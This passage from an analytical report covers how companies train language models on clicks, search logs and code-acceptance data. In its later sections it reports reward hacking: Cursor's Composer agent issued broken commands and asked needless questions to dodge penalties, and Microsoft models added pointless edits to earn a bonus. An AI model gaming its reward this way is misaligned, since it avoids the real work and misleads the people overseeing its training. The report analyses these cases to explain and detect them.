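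Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, but not more ads. This suggests that they liked the suggestions, but it also gave Meta's system more texts to choose from in the AdLlama group. Some of the extra clicks may therefore have come from the larger selection rather than from better writing.

### Did the click data make the difference?

The test can't show that clicks are better training data than paid judgements. The older model had learned to imitate rewritten ads, some written by a larger language model and some by contractors, who did not compare texts. AdLlama started from that same model and was then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward based on clicks. The two models therefore differed in both reinforcement learning and click data.

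To separate the two, Meta would have needed a third group of advertisers using a model trained with the same reinforcement learning but with a reward based on annotators' comparisons. If that model had also raised click-through rates by 6.7%, the private data would have had no advantage over comparisons that a company can buy. Jiang and colleagues argue that a click-through rate combines the reactions of thousands of people, whereas an annotator's preferences may be noisy and may not match the advertiser's goals. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

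Results from Alibaba suggest how much the training method can matter. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, trained models to write product titles for the company's shopping platform. They compared several ways of using the same click data, testing each against titles written by people:

| Method | Share of products where the AI title got a higher click-through rate | Change in overall click-through rate |
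|---|---|---|
| A simple prompt, with no click training | 41.0% | −9.8% |
| Imitating the style of a good title for a similar product | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Imitating the title with the highest click-through rate for each product | 52.3% | +0.9% |
| Learning from pairs of winning and losing titles | 56.0% | +3.5% |
| The same, with more weight on large and reliable wins | 60.2% | +4.8% |

Learning from pairs instead of imitating winners added about 2.6 percentage points with the same source of data. Changing the method alone can produce a gain, so it is harder to credit AdLlama's improvement to the clicks. But every method in the last three rows used click results, and Alibaba didn't test paid comparisons either.

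### Other click-trained ad writers

Alibaba could run experiments on its platform that an outside company could not. Chen and colleagues generated a million titles for 200,000 products and showed them to 5% of the platform's traffic for two weeks, alongside the human-written titles. At the same time, they ran the same experiment on a separate group of users.

The duplicate helped them deal with noise. In an earlier attempt, the team had trained on 50,000 pairs without it, and the resulting titles beat human ones for only 42.1% of products. Most products had too few views for a reliable comparison. In the improved method, each pair has a weight:

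weight = gain × confidence

The gain is the winning title's lead in click-through rate, divided by the largest lead for that product and multiplied by 2.5. The confidence is 1 if the same title won in both groups of users and 0.5 otherwise. Suppose one AI title beats the human title by 0.4 points in both groups, and another beats it by 0.1 points in the first group but loses in the second. The first pair gets a weight of 2.5 and the second 0.31, so the larger, more consistent win counts eight times as much. After the company fully deployed the system, click-through rates were 1.11% higher than with human-written titles, and revenue per thousand views was 1.02% higher.

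Meta and Alibaba had the same kind of data but chose different algorithms. Meta trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning. At Alibaba, Chen and colleagues considered their click data too noisy and too slow to arrive for this approach, so they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The kind of data therefore doesn't determine the algorithm, although the amount and quality may influence it. Meta had an archive of 7 million pairs, whereas Alibaba had to collect its own.

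Researchers at Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, trained a model to write ads that increase conversions (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *RELATE*). A conversion is when someone clicks an ad and then does what the advertiser wants, such as buying something. Jiang and colleagues had considered conversions the real goal, but used clicks because conversions were too rare to measure well. Baidu's researchers trained a model to predict both clicks and conversions, and used the predicted conversion rate as part of the reward.

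When Baidu trained a model on only this goal and basic length and format rules, the predicted conversion rate was 0.450%, up from 0.128% with the rules alone. But a combined score for correctness, relevance and compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.66, and the ads became more repetitive. Baidu therefore added rewards for those qualities and a penalty for overused phrases. In the final system, the combined score rose to 0.94, but the predicted conversion rate was only 0.203%, less than half the rate before these changes.

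These results are direct evidence that conversion data, a commercial signal, did not teach the model to keep its ads correct and compliant. Baidu had to use other sources for that, including rules, an AI judge and records of past violations. The measurements come from partway through training, and the high conversion figure is the reward model's own estimate, which reward hacking may have inflated. Wang and colleagues also found that, in a live test, the full system increased conversions by 9.19% compared with Baidu's older model. A model that only imitated successful ads achieved part of that gain, 5.25%.

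### Ratings from people who usually disagree

Hearts and clicks reward popularity, but X, formerly Twitter, has data that can reward agreement between opposing groups. In its Community Notes system, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

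Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain the formula at the heart of the system, which predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generously this user rates notes. The term f_u · f_n measures how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The note's own helpfulness, after accounting for these other terms, is i_n, which the system uses to decide whether to publish the note.

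Suppose μ and i_u are zero and raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1. One note gets a 1 from everyone in the first camp and a 0 from everyone in the second. The formula fits these ratings with i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0.5. Another note averages 0.7 in both camps, so its i_n is 0.7 and its f_n is 0. If 80% of the raters belong to the first camp, the first note has the higher average rating (0.8 against 0.7), but the second has the higher helpfulness score, i_n (0.7 against 0.5).

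Li and colleagues, who include members of X's Community Notes team, propose using this score to train language models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note, and the system would calculate i_n from those predictions and use it as the reward. An ordinary reward model has no term that separates broad agreement from strong approval from one side, so this is a clear example of a method designed around an unusual kind of data.

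A model trained this way might still learn to write notes that are persuasive but false, which the researchers call "helpfulness hacking", or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding novelty, to keep the model trying different approaches. The proposal includes no trained model, so there is no evidence yet of how well the method works.

X introduced a related system, Collaborative Notes, in February 2026. Its chatbot Grok writes a first draft, and volunteers rate it and suggest changes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, describing the system as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback". It's unclear from the quote whether X trains Grok on the ratings or just gives it the suggestions when Grok rewrites a note.

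In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of notes and 211,850 ratings and suggestions from this system's first three months. Feedback generally made the notes more helpful, especially when people challenged a draft's main claim. Grok was more likely to adopt factual corrections and extra context than opinions about whether a post needed a note. Yet the collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone. De and colleagues point to a shortage of ratings as a major cause. The groups also aren't fully comparable, because collaborative notes mostly appear on posts that attract no other notes. The measured improvement comes from revising individual notes and does not show that the underlying model got better.

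Community Notes data is also public, unlike Meta's hearts and clicks. X publishes the notes, anonymised ratings and the code for the scoring algorithm, so anyone could try the proposed training method. In 2025, X began letting outside developers build bots that write notes. The community's ratings can help those developers improve their AI agents, according to a statement from X quoted by Social Media Today. X still has an advantage because it controls the live system that produces new ratings. The kind of data shaped the proposed method, even though the existing ratings are not proprietary.

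### What these methods take from recommendation systems

Recommendation systems predict which post, video or product someone will choose next, and companies have long trained them on clicks, views and likes. Han and colleagues place their work in this tradition and cite the recommendation systems of YouTube and Facebook as forerunners. The heart predictor differs mainly in that it scores a chatbot's replies.

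The other projects also use borrowed methods. Baidu's conversion predictor uses a design common in advertising, and Alibaba's duplicate experiment is a standard way to check whether ad results are stable. The Community Notes formula is a form of matrix factorisation, a classic technique for recommending films and products. Jay Baxter, who originally led the machine learning work, says in Baxter, Coleman and colleagues' *The Making of Community Notes* that he previously worked on recommender systems.

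This evidence is consistent with the idea that a company's existing staff, metrics and testing systems influence its choice of method, but doesn't prove it. Researchers may cite recommendation systems because the problems are similar, and Jiang and colleagues present their method as an extension of RLHF, which came from language model research. Most of these projects take their signal and live test from recommendation and advertising, and their training algorithm from language model research.

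Unreliable reward predictions are a much bigger problem for language models than for ordinary recommendation systems. A recommender chooses among posts or products that already exist, while a language model can write text unlike anything in the logs, where the reward model's predictions are least reliable. This helps explain why the goodbyes and the repetitive ads appeared, and why the companies added penalties, annotators and compliance checks to supplement the original signal.

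Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot and does not run a social feed or an ad platform, also trained a model to predict users' behaviour and turned the predictions into a reward. This suggests that a company doesn't need a background in advertising to develop this kind of method, and that having a product that records what users do next may be enough.

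## What do companies build from search logs?

Search engines also record what users do after a search. But they mostly show people documents that someone else wrote, so their logs contain far more evidence about documents than about a model's wording. The logs are therefore more useful for choosing which documents to give a model before it answers than for judging the answer.

### What a search log records

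The antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, United States v. Google, produced a detailed public description of a search log. The opinion on remedies (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) describes Glue, a Google system that works as a "super query log". For each search, Glue stores the query, the user's location and device type, the results Google showed, what the user clicked or hovered over, and how long they stayed on the results page. One part of Glue, called Navboost, is essentially a giant table of queries and clicks. Google trains it on 13 months of data, which is as much as Microsoft's Bing receives in over 17 years.

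Rephrased searches are informative too, because someone who rewords a query straight away probably didn't find what they wanted. *AGR* (2026) describes a retrieval model that reduced rephrased queries by 0.69% in a week-long test on a live search engine (95% confidence interval 0.20% to 1.13%). Its developers conclude that more users were satisfied with their first query. That is plausible, but people also stop rephrasing when they give up.

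Engineers can use these records almost directly to train a model that ranks search results. *From Item-Only to Query-Item* (2026) describes such a model for the Chinese search engine Quark. The model learns from clicks, time spent and conversions, and its developers drew 488 million records of displayed results from 18 days of logs. They argue that public search datasets are far too small for their method and mostly lack records of user behaviour. The method therefore depends on private data, but it ranks documents and does not write answers.

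Clicks become less informative when a model writes the answer. If someone reads an AI summary and leaves without clicking, the summary may have been correct or just convincing. A search company can still use its logs to find good documents and train the model to base its answers on them, which is a reason to expect search companies to favour grounding. To check whether an answer matches the documents, the company needs data other than clicks.

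### How Google's search data reaches Gemini

The court record makes it possible to trace how users' clicks affect the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot:

1. People search on Google and click on results.
2. Google trains a ranking model called RankEmbed on a sample of these logs, along with human raters' scores for the quality of search results.
3. A system called FastSearch uses RankEmbed's signals to produce a short ranked list of web results. It is faster than Google's full search engine because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality.
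4. Gemini reads the results and uses them in its answer.

RankEmbed's training sample came from 70 days of logs according to the court, but from a single month according to a trial exhibit published by the U.S. Department of Justice. Either way, RankEmbed needed only a small fraction of Google's data. It was trained on a hundredth as much data as earlier ranking models and still gave better results, so a bigger archive doesn't bring a proportionally bigger advantage.

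In this process, clicks influence which documents Gemini reads, but they do not reward or penalise what it writes. Google also does not use query and click data to pre-train its base Gemini models. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified that the company considered doing so but decided the benefits weren't worth the cost.

Google's use of search data in post-training is less clear. The company uses "Search data" to fine-tune the Gemini model behind AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results page. But the plaintiffs never established what kind of data this was, how much Google used or how much it mattered. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the evidence that Google trains Gemini on user interactions "sparse". It also found that the Gemini app had no distinct advantage over rival chatbots in factuality.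 These findings depend on what the plaintiffs could prove in 2025, so they don't rule out a larger role for clicks in Gemini's training. Based on them, the court left Gemini's training data out of its orders to share search data.

A shortage of search data can also make it harder for a chatbot to write the search query it needs to find documents. In testimony published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Michael Schechter of Microsoft gave the example of someone asking the company's Copilot chatbot about nearby pizza restaurants. If Bing gets few local searches, he said, Copilot might not be able to write a good query. Microsoft would benefit from access to Google's data, so it had an interest in making this argument.

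### How RedNote trains a model to answer searches

A company can use its search logs to train a model that writes answers, as RedNote did with SearchLLM. The model receives a query, the user's earlier searches in the session, and a pool of posts and web pages. It works out what the user needs, selects evidence and writes an answer. Wu and colleagues trained it on 500,000 examples from RedNote's logs, including queries that had led to complaints. These examples had no labels, so the company needed another source of judgements about the answers.

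The reward has two layers. The first contains nine hard constraints. Four concern truthfulness, such as making only supported claims and refusing to answer when there is no evidence. Three concern basic quality, such as not contradicting itself, and two concern format and length. The second contains softer objectives, such as answering the question the user asked, using relevant evidence, covering several aspects of the topic and putting the main answer first.

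Simple rules check format and length, and AI judges built on DeepSeek-R1 handle criteria that require understanding the text. To calibrate the judges, one group of annotators scored answers without seeing the judges' reasoning, so it could not sway them. Another group saw the reasoning and the cited evidence, which helped them spot subtle errors. When the groups disagreed, senior experts decided. The finished system agreed with experts on which of two answers was better about 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 72% for two other types of AI judge.

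Using the log this way took a lot of labelling and computing power. RedNote collected 40,000 labelled examples to calibrate the judges and train the alternatives it compared them with. During training, 16 of the 18 groups of processors ran the reward system, leaving two for the model being trained.

### How the gated reward works

Adding up all the scores would let a model make up for a false claim by being concise and well organised. Wu and colleagues therefore multiply the two layers:

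R = B × U

U is a weighted average of the softer scores, with weights chosen by experts. B combines the m hard constraints, whose scores s₁ to sₘ each lie between 0 and 1:

B = [(s₁ + δ)/(1 + δ) × … × (sₘ + δ)/(1 + δ)]^(1/m)

If every constraint scores 1, B is 1 and the reward equals U. The small number δ keeps a single zero score from reducing the whole reward to zero, which would make training unstable. RedNote set δ to 0.01.

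Suppose there are only three constraints, and a well-written answer passes two but contains an invented fact. Its hard scores are 1, 1 and 0, so

B = (1 × 1 × 0.01/1.01)^(1/3) ≈ 0.21.

If the answer with the invented fact has a softer score of 0.9, its reward is about 0.19. A duller but accurate answer that passes all three constraints and has a softer score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5. A simple average of the two layers would have ranked the answer with the invented fact higher, with 0.78 against 0.75 for the accurate one.

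The gate is weaker with RedNote's actual list because each constraint counts less when there are more of them. If all nine count separately, completely failing one makes B about 0.60. The answer with the invented fact then gets 0.54 and scores higher than the duller but accurate one. Wu and colleagues call these constraints "non-negotiable", but under this formula a model can still violate one and make up for it with a large enough improvement in style and usefulness.

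Training also depends on how an answer compares with others. The system generates 16 answers to each query and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If most of the 16 contain invented facts, an answer with invented facts can still score above average and be reinforced.

### What RedNote's tests show

Wu and colleagues compared the gated reward with a weighted sum of the same scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained with the gated reward scored 0.984 for avoiding hallucinations, against 0.971 for the weighted sum and 0.918 for the model before reinforcement learning. It scored 0.709 for handling evidence, against 0.586 for the weighted sum. The reward system that trained the models also produced these scores, so part of the gain may come from learning to score well on that system. Human experts also favoured the gated version in a blind comparison of answers to 1,000 queries.

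In Wu and colleagues' final results, the weighted sum improved performance on all three groups of hard constraints over the starting model, although they say that it sacrifices those constraints for better style. The gate mostly improved performance more, but it was not needed to prevent a collapse.

In a live A/B test, 10% of RedNote's traffic went to each version. The share of sessions in which users spent more than five seconds on the answer rose by 1.03% in relative terms, and immediate repeat searches fell by 2.81%. Both changes were statistically significant. But spending five seconds on an answer is weak evidence that it satisfied the user, and someone can be satisfied with a false answer. RedNote also has people audit a sample of answers for severe errors every day.

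The live test compared SearchLLM with the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much the gate contributed. Wu and colleagues also didn't train a version to increase reading time or reduce repeat searches, so it's unknown whether rules and AI judges were better rewards than the behaviour in RedNote's own logs.

### Training on clicks to suggest the next question

Companies train on clicks when the click itself is the goal. Many AI assistants suggest follow-up questions that users can click, and a suggestion that nobody clicks has little use. In *From Prompting to Alignment*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict clicks on Baidu's suggestions, then used its predictions to train the language model that writes them.

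*CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether predicting click-through rates helps when a company already has the real clicks. It compared models trained on raw clicks with models trained on predicted click-through rates. The two tasks were suggesting general follow-up questions and suggesting snippets for creative writing. The table shows the change in click-through rate relative to a model with no click training.

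| Training method | General questions, raw clicks | General questions, predicted rates | Creative writing, raw clicks | Creative writing, predicted rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good suggestions | +4.61% | +19.44% | +0.76% | +4.45% |
| KTO (learning from examples marked good or bad) | −1.61% | +30.78% | −1.69% | +7.63% |
| SimPO (a simplified form of DPO) | −1.71% | +32.99% | +1.91% | +16.98% |
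| DPO (learning from pairs) | −1.42% | +60.15% | +1.54% | +25.51% |

For general questions, all three preference methods lowered the click-through rate when they used raw clicks and raised it substantially when they used predicted rates. Min and colleagues write that raw clicks caused an overall decline in both tasks, but for creative writing only KTO did worse than the baseline. The declines are also small, and the results table gives no margins of error. The evidence that predicted rates work better than raw clicks is much stronger than the evidence that raw clicks do harm.

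Companies train click predictors on search logs mostly because individual clicks are noisy. Suppose people click one suggestion 6% of the time and another 4% of the time. If each appears once and only one gets a click, the worse suggestion gets it about 40% of the time. When that happens, a method that learns from the pair trains on the wrong answer. A predictor trained on two weeks of logs can average over many similar cases and estimate that the first suggestion is better. It can also account for a suggestion's position on the screen.

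A missing click is especially ambiguous because the user may have been finished. The preference methods treat unclicked suggestions as bad examples, while imitation learns only from the clicked ones. This may be why imitating raw clicks helped in both tasks.

In their earlier paper, Min and colleagues found that the predictor favoured long suggestions and that the best-scoring lists often repeated nearly the same question. In the later experiment, DPO with predicted click-through rates reduced the diversity score for general questions from 85.6 to 65.7. Baidu then added training pairs with similar predicted rates but different levels of diversity, as judged by a model trained on human labels. In the full system, which also included other changes, diversity recovered to 86.0 and the click-through rate rose by 70.36%.

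A predictor also becomes less reliable as the language model changes, because it learned from the old model's suggestions. Min and colleagues deal with this by retraining the predictor on the same logs with new weights:

weight = probability of the list under the new model / probability under the old model

Baidu keeps each weight within a narrow range around 1 so that no single example dominates. The weights make the predictor learn more from old suggestions that the new model would still make, so Baidu can reuse its logs for several rounds of training before it has to collect new clicks.

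### ByteDance's version

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built a similar system for its Cici chatbot. In *From Clicks to Preference*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed that users tend to click the first of three suggestions whatever its quality. They therefore kept only cases where a user had clicked the second or third suggestion, and paired the clicked suggestion with one above it that the user had skipped. This removed a lot of data but left choices that position alone could not explain.

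Their reward model also estimates how uncertain it is. It gives each suggestion an average score μ and a standard deviation s, and calculates

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(1 + (π/8)(s_A² + s_B²)))

Here σ is again the logistic function and π is the number 3.14…. With no uncertainty, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of being preferred. That chance falls to 68% if both standard deviations are 1, and to 62% if both are 2. During training, the reward is also higher for suggestions the model is more certain about.

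In a week-long live test, imitation using data based on users' clicks raised the click-through rate by 24.73% over a model that only had a carefully written prompt. Reinforcement learning increased the gain to 34.03% with the new reward model and 31.20% with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, so most of the improvement came from the simpler steps. A cruder form of imitation, which copied all three suggestions whenever a user clicked any of them, raised the rate by 11.27%. Noisy clicks can therefore be useful without a click predictor, though ByteDance did not test the preference methods that failed on Baidu's raw clicks.

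Yin and colleagues also found that clicks were not enough on their own. The reward model chose the clicked suggestion in about 67% of pairs, but only 59% when the suggestions came from a newer model. The researchers added rules, AI judgements and a penalty for text that the original model was unlikely to produce. Without this penalty, the model sometimes wrote badly formatted text that scored well but was useless.

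Cici is a chatbot rather than a search engine, so a company doesn't need search logs to use this method. ByteDance and Baidu both have assistants with clickable suggestions.

### Grounding with and without search logs

Google was working on grounding before Gemini. *LaMDA*, by Thoppilan and colleagues (2022), describes a Google chatbot that could look up information with a search tool. Crowdworkers talked to it, checked its claims and rewrote its replies, and the model learned to imitate their searches and corrections. DeepMind, which has the same parent company, built Sparrow, a chatbot that could support its answers with text from Google Search. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow with feedback from people who chose between its answers and tried to make it break its rules. On factual questions, its evidence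 supported the answer 78% of the time.

LaMDA and Sparrow fit the idea that a search company will favour grounding, although both learned from human judgements rather than search clicks. But OpenAI developed a similar method without owning a search engine. *WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021) gave a version of GPT-3 a simple text browser that sent its searches to Bing. The model learned from about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between answers. People preferred its best answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

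WebGPT had to collect references so that people could check its facts more easily. Any lab that pays people to judge factual answers has the same reason to ground them in sources, whether or not it owns search logs. The WebGPT paper also appeared before the LaMDA and Sparrow papers, so OpenAI was not simply copying them.

OpenAI had a harder time getting good search results. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reports that OpenAI asked Google for a partnership to ground its models and Google declined. OpenAI then built its own index because of quality problems with other search providers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, estimated in testimony published by the U.S. Department of Justice that slightly more than half of what users want from ChatGPT depends on uncommon queries. Rival search companies testified that Google's data would help them most with these queries. OpenAI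 chose grounding without having search logs, but lacking them probably made the method harder to use well.

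## What do companies build from the use of coding tools?

Makers of coding tools avoid one problem that search companies have, because their own models write the text and their logs show what users did with it. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), a study of security problems in these tools, explains that a programmer typically presses Tab to accept a suggestion or Escape to dismiss it. She may also ignore it, edit it after accepting it, or delete it a few minutes later. The company therefore learns her reaction within seconds or minutes, without having to ask.

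### When should Cursor Tab make a suggestion?

Cursor's autocomplete, called Tab, runs whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor. Even a perfect model could not always know what she will do next, and wrong suggestions are distracting, so the best response is often to show nothing. GitHub's Copilot once used a separate filter for this. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted the suggestion model itself to learn when to show something, so it turned acceptances and rejections into a reward. In simplified form, the model gets:

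- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if she rejects it
- 0 if it shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance gets −0.15, so the model does better by not showing the second one. To set a different threshold t, Cursor could use rewards of 1 − t and −t. The company can measure how often people accept suggestions from its log, but it has to decide how many interruptions an accepted suggestion is worth. At 25%, three rejections cancel out one acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other parts of the code.

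The training update uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = E[R · ∇ log π(a | s)]

J is the average reward, s is the state of the code, and a is the model's action, which may be to show nothing. R is the reward for that action, π(a | s) is the probability that the model chooses it, and ∇ gives the direction in which to adjust the model's weights. The update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely.

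E is an average over the current model's actions, so Cursor needs on-policy data. It collects new reactions after every update, whereas Baidu reweighted old clicks to get round the same problem. At 400 million requests a day, a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours covers 25 to 33 million requests. Cursor hasn't published how many requests an update needs, but a product with a thousandth of its traffic would collect far fewer reactions in the same time.

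The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions should have stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was fewer interruptions. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25. The new one would make 79 and they would still accept about 25, but the number they did not accept would fall from 75 to about 54. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these results.

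### Copilot gets similar results from a different reward

GitHub has the same kind of data as Cursor, but it used a different reward for Copilot's "next edit suggestions", which predict changes near the cursor. A large reasoning model grades each suggestion against written criteria, which GitHub's staff update when they find new kinds of unhelpful edit. The table compares A/B test results for GitHub's 2025 releases with Cursor's figures. The last column multiplies the first two changes together.

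| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Copilot's November release came close to Cursor's result without using acceptance as the reward, which is evidence that a company with acceptance data doesn't have to train on it directly. It doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, because the products started from different models and GitHub also changed its prompts and training data.

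GitHub still needed records of how people edit code. It first trained a model on internal pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. That model tended not to edit unfinished code and performed worse than a model without this training. Pull requests leave out intermediate steps, abandoned edits and moments when the right action is to do nothing. GitHub therefore recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, and found that a small, carefully selected dataset worked better than a larger, less selective one.

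Limited access to customers' data may help explain why GitHub chose an AI grader. GitHub had been training on interactions from Microsoft employees, which raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. According to *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub would begin using individual Copilot users' data on 24 April 2026 unless they opted out, and would continue to exclude business customers' data.

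Wider access had not led the company to switch to Cursor's method by November 2026. That month, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) described a newer Microsoft model that also learns from an AI grader. The model makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0. An attempt earns a 1 only if the edit has a valid format, the code still compiles if it did before, and the AI grader gives the edit at least 0.8 out of 1.

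Users' reactions affect this reward indirectly. Microsoft compared the judge's grades with records of which suggestions users had accepted or rejected, and an AI agent revised the grading instructions to reduce the disagreements. After 24 rounds, the judge wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer, measured on the same examples that guided the revisions. This method also uses on-policy data, but the judge can grade a new model's suggestions straight away, so Microsoft doesn't have to release each update to users before making the next one.

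### What an acceptance measures

Microsoft's experiments show that users' reactions to suggested code depend on more than the code itself. In one A/B test, Gong and colleagues kept the same model but stopped the editor from showing a suggestion again after the user had ignored it. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, with no significant change in acceptances. If Microsoft had also changed the model in that test, it could have wrongly attributed the drop in dismissals to a better model.

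Programmers may also accept code that they soon remove. When Microsoft replaced two models with one, without adapting the editor, the number of accepted suggestions rose by a statistically insignificant 2.9%. But the number of accepted characters that programmers had not reverted after five minutes fell by 11.6%. Gong and colleagues had suspected from an earlier test that programmers were accepting promising but incomplete suggestions and then rewriting them. Shorter suggestions would also reduce the number of characters kept, even if programmers kept everything they accepted.

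A reward based on whether developers accept a coding suggestion can reflect who saw the suggestion as well as how good it was. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted a larger share of past ones.

### Real-time training of Composer

Cursor also makes a coding agent called Composer, which can edit files and run commands. Programmers don't just accept or reject a line of its code, so Cursor needs other signs of success. Daily Dose of DS, in a course on reinforcement learning, says Cursor announced its method in March 2026. Possible signals, according to the course, include whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message.

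Each training cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from users' interactions with the current version of the model, converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases the new version if it finds no significant regressions. Jackson and colleagues report that the reward is noisy, so they need large batches of data to see progress. They also keep the data nearly on-policy (generated by the version being trained, or one close to it), because older data would make it easier to keep optimising the reward after the model has stopped improving.

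In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. The two measures of user satisfaction changed much less than Tab's acceptance rate, and Cursor published no margins of error for them.

Besides issuing the deliberately broken commands described earlier, Composer learned to ask needless clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it could not lose reward for code it did not write. The share of responses that included edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

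Both hacks let the agent escape a penalty by avoiding the task. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit loses 1, and asking a question earns 0. If the agent has a 30% chance of success, attempting the edit earns −0.4 on average, so asking earns more. Tab's reward deliberately works the same way. Showing no suggestion earns 0, and the programmer can keep typing. But someone who asks Composer to do a task wants it done, so a reward of 0 for avoiding it teaches the wrong behaviour.

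### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a company trains on a live product, but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done. They are right that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, but that condition is hard to meet.

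Users can expose a fault only if they notice it and the company's records reflect their reaction. Cursor discarded the examples with broken commands, so any frustration in those conversations could not affect the training. Cursor's staff found the needless questions through monitoring, and the reward did not correct the problem on its own.

A more serious problem is code that looks right but isn't. If programmers accept a safe suggestion and one with a hidden security flaw equally often, both earn Tab the same reward. Checking whether an edit stays in the code helps when people find a bug quickly and remove it. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that appears weeks later won't affect the reward.

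Microsoft's experience suggests that a company can also catch cheating without training on users' reactions. When Gong and colleagues gave a bonus for responses with several good edits, some models began adding pointless ones, such as trivial comments. In offline tests, the AI judge accepted a median of 30.7% of suggestions from models trained with the bonus, compared with 34.4% from models trained without it. The comparison involved only nine models of each type, and the two groups also differed in other ways. Live tests of models from this stage of development also showed more dismissals, so users' reactions did provide a warning. Cursor's argument is therefore reasonable for annoying behaviour that users see immediately, but much weaker for hidden faults.

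### What programmers' messages reveal

Acceptance is a less useful signal for a coding chatbot, because a programmer may ask for an explanation and have nothing to accept. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) looked for signs of satisfaction in what programmers typed next to Cider Chat, an assistant in Google's internal code editor. The data were nine weeks of logs from 372 developers, containing about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 user messages, each with a reply.

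Developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of replies. To get more feedback, the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify each developer message after the first as a positive, negative or neutral reaction to the previous reply. The model often misclassified pasted error messages as complaints, so a second step separated them from the developer's own words.

This method works in any conversation with at least two user messages, or about 67% of conversations. But about 75% of all messages were neutral about the previous reply, while 7% were negative and 1% were positive. The method therefore found a useful signal in about 8% of messages, still 13 times as many as the ratings covered.

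The classifier agreed with human labels 75% of the time. Developers with more positive messages in the first four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who returned. Nam and colleagues suggest using the method to find conversations worth studying or training on, but did not train a model this way. They warn that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

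### Learning from the code people keep

A programmer who rejects a suggestion often then writes the correct code herself. In *Echo*, published in May 2026, Hande Dong, Xiaoyun Liang and colleagues used this code to train CodeBuddy, a coding assistant used by developers at Tencent Cloud. The code gives the model more information than a rejection alone, because it shows what the programmer wanted.

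The method works in four steps:

1. When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, the system remembers the code immediately before and after the cursor.
2. It watches the gap between them until the programmer edits another file or changes the surrounding code, then records what is in the gap.
3. A larger language model shortens this to the piece of code the programmer needed at the time.
4. An AI checker removes examples with errors, unsafe code or personal information, and the remaining ones become model answers for CodeBuddy to imitate.

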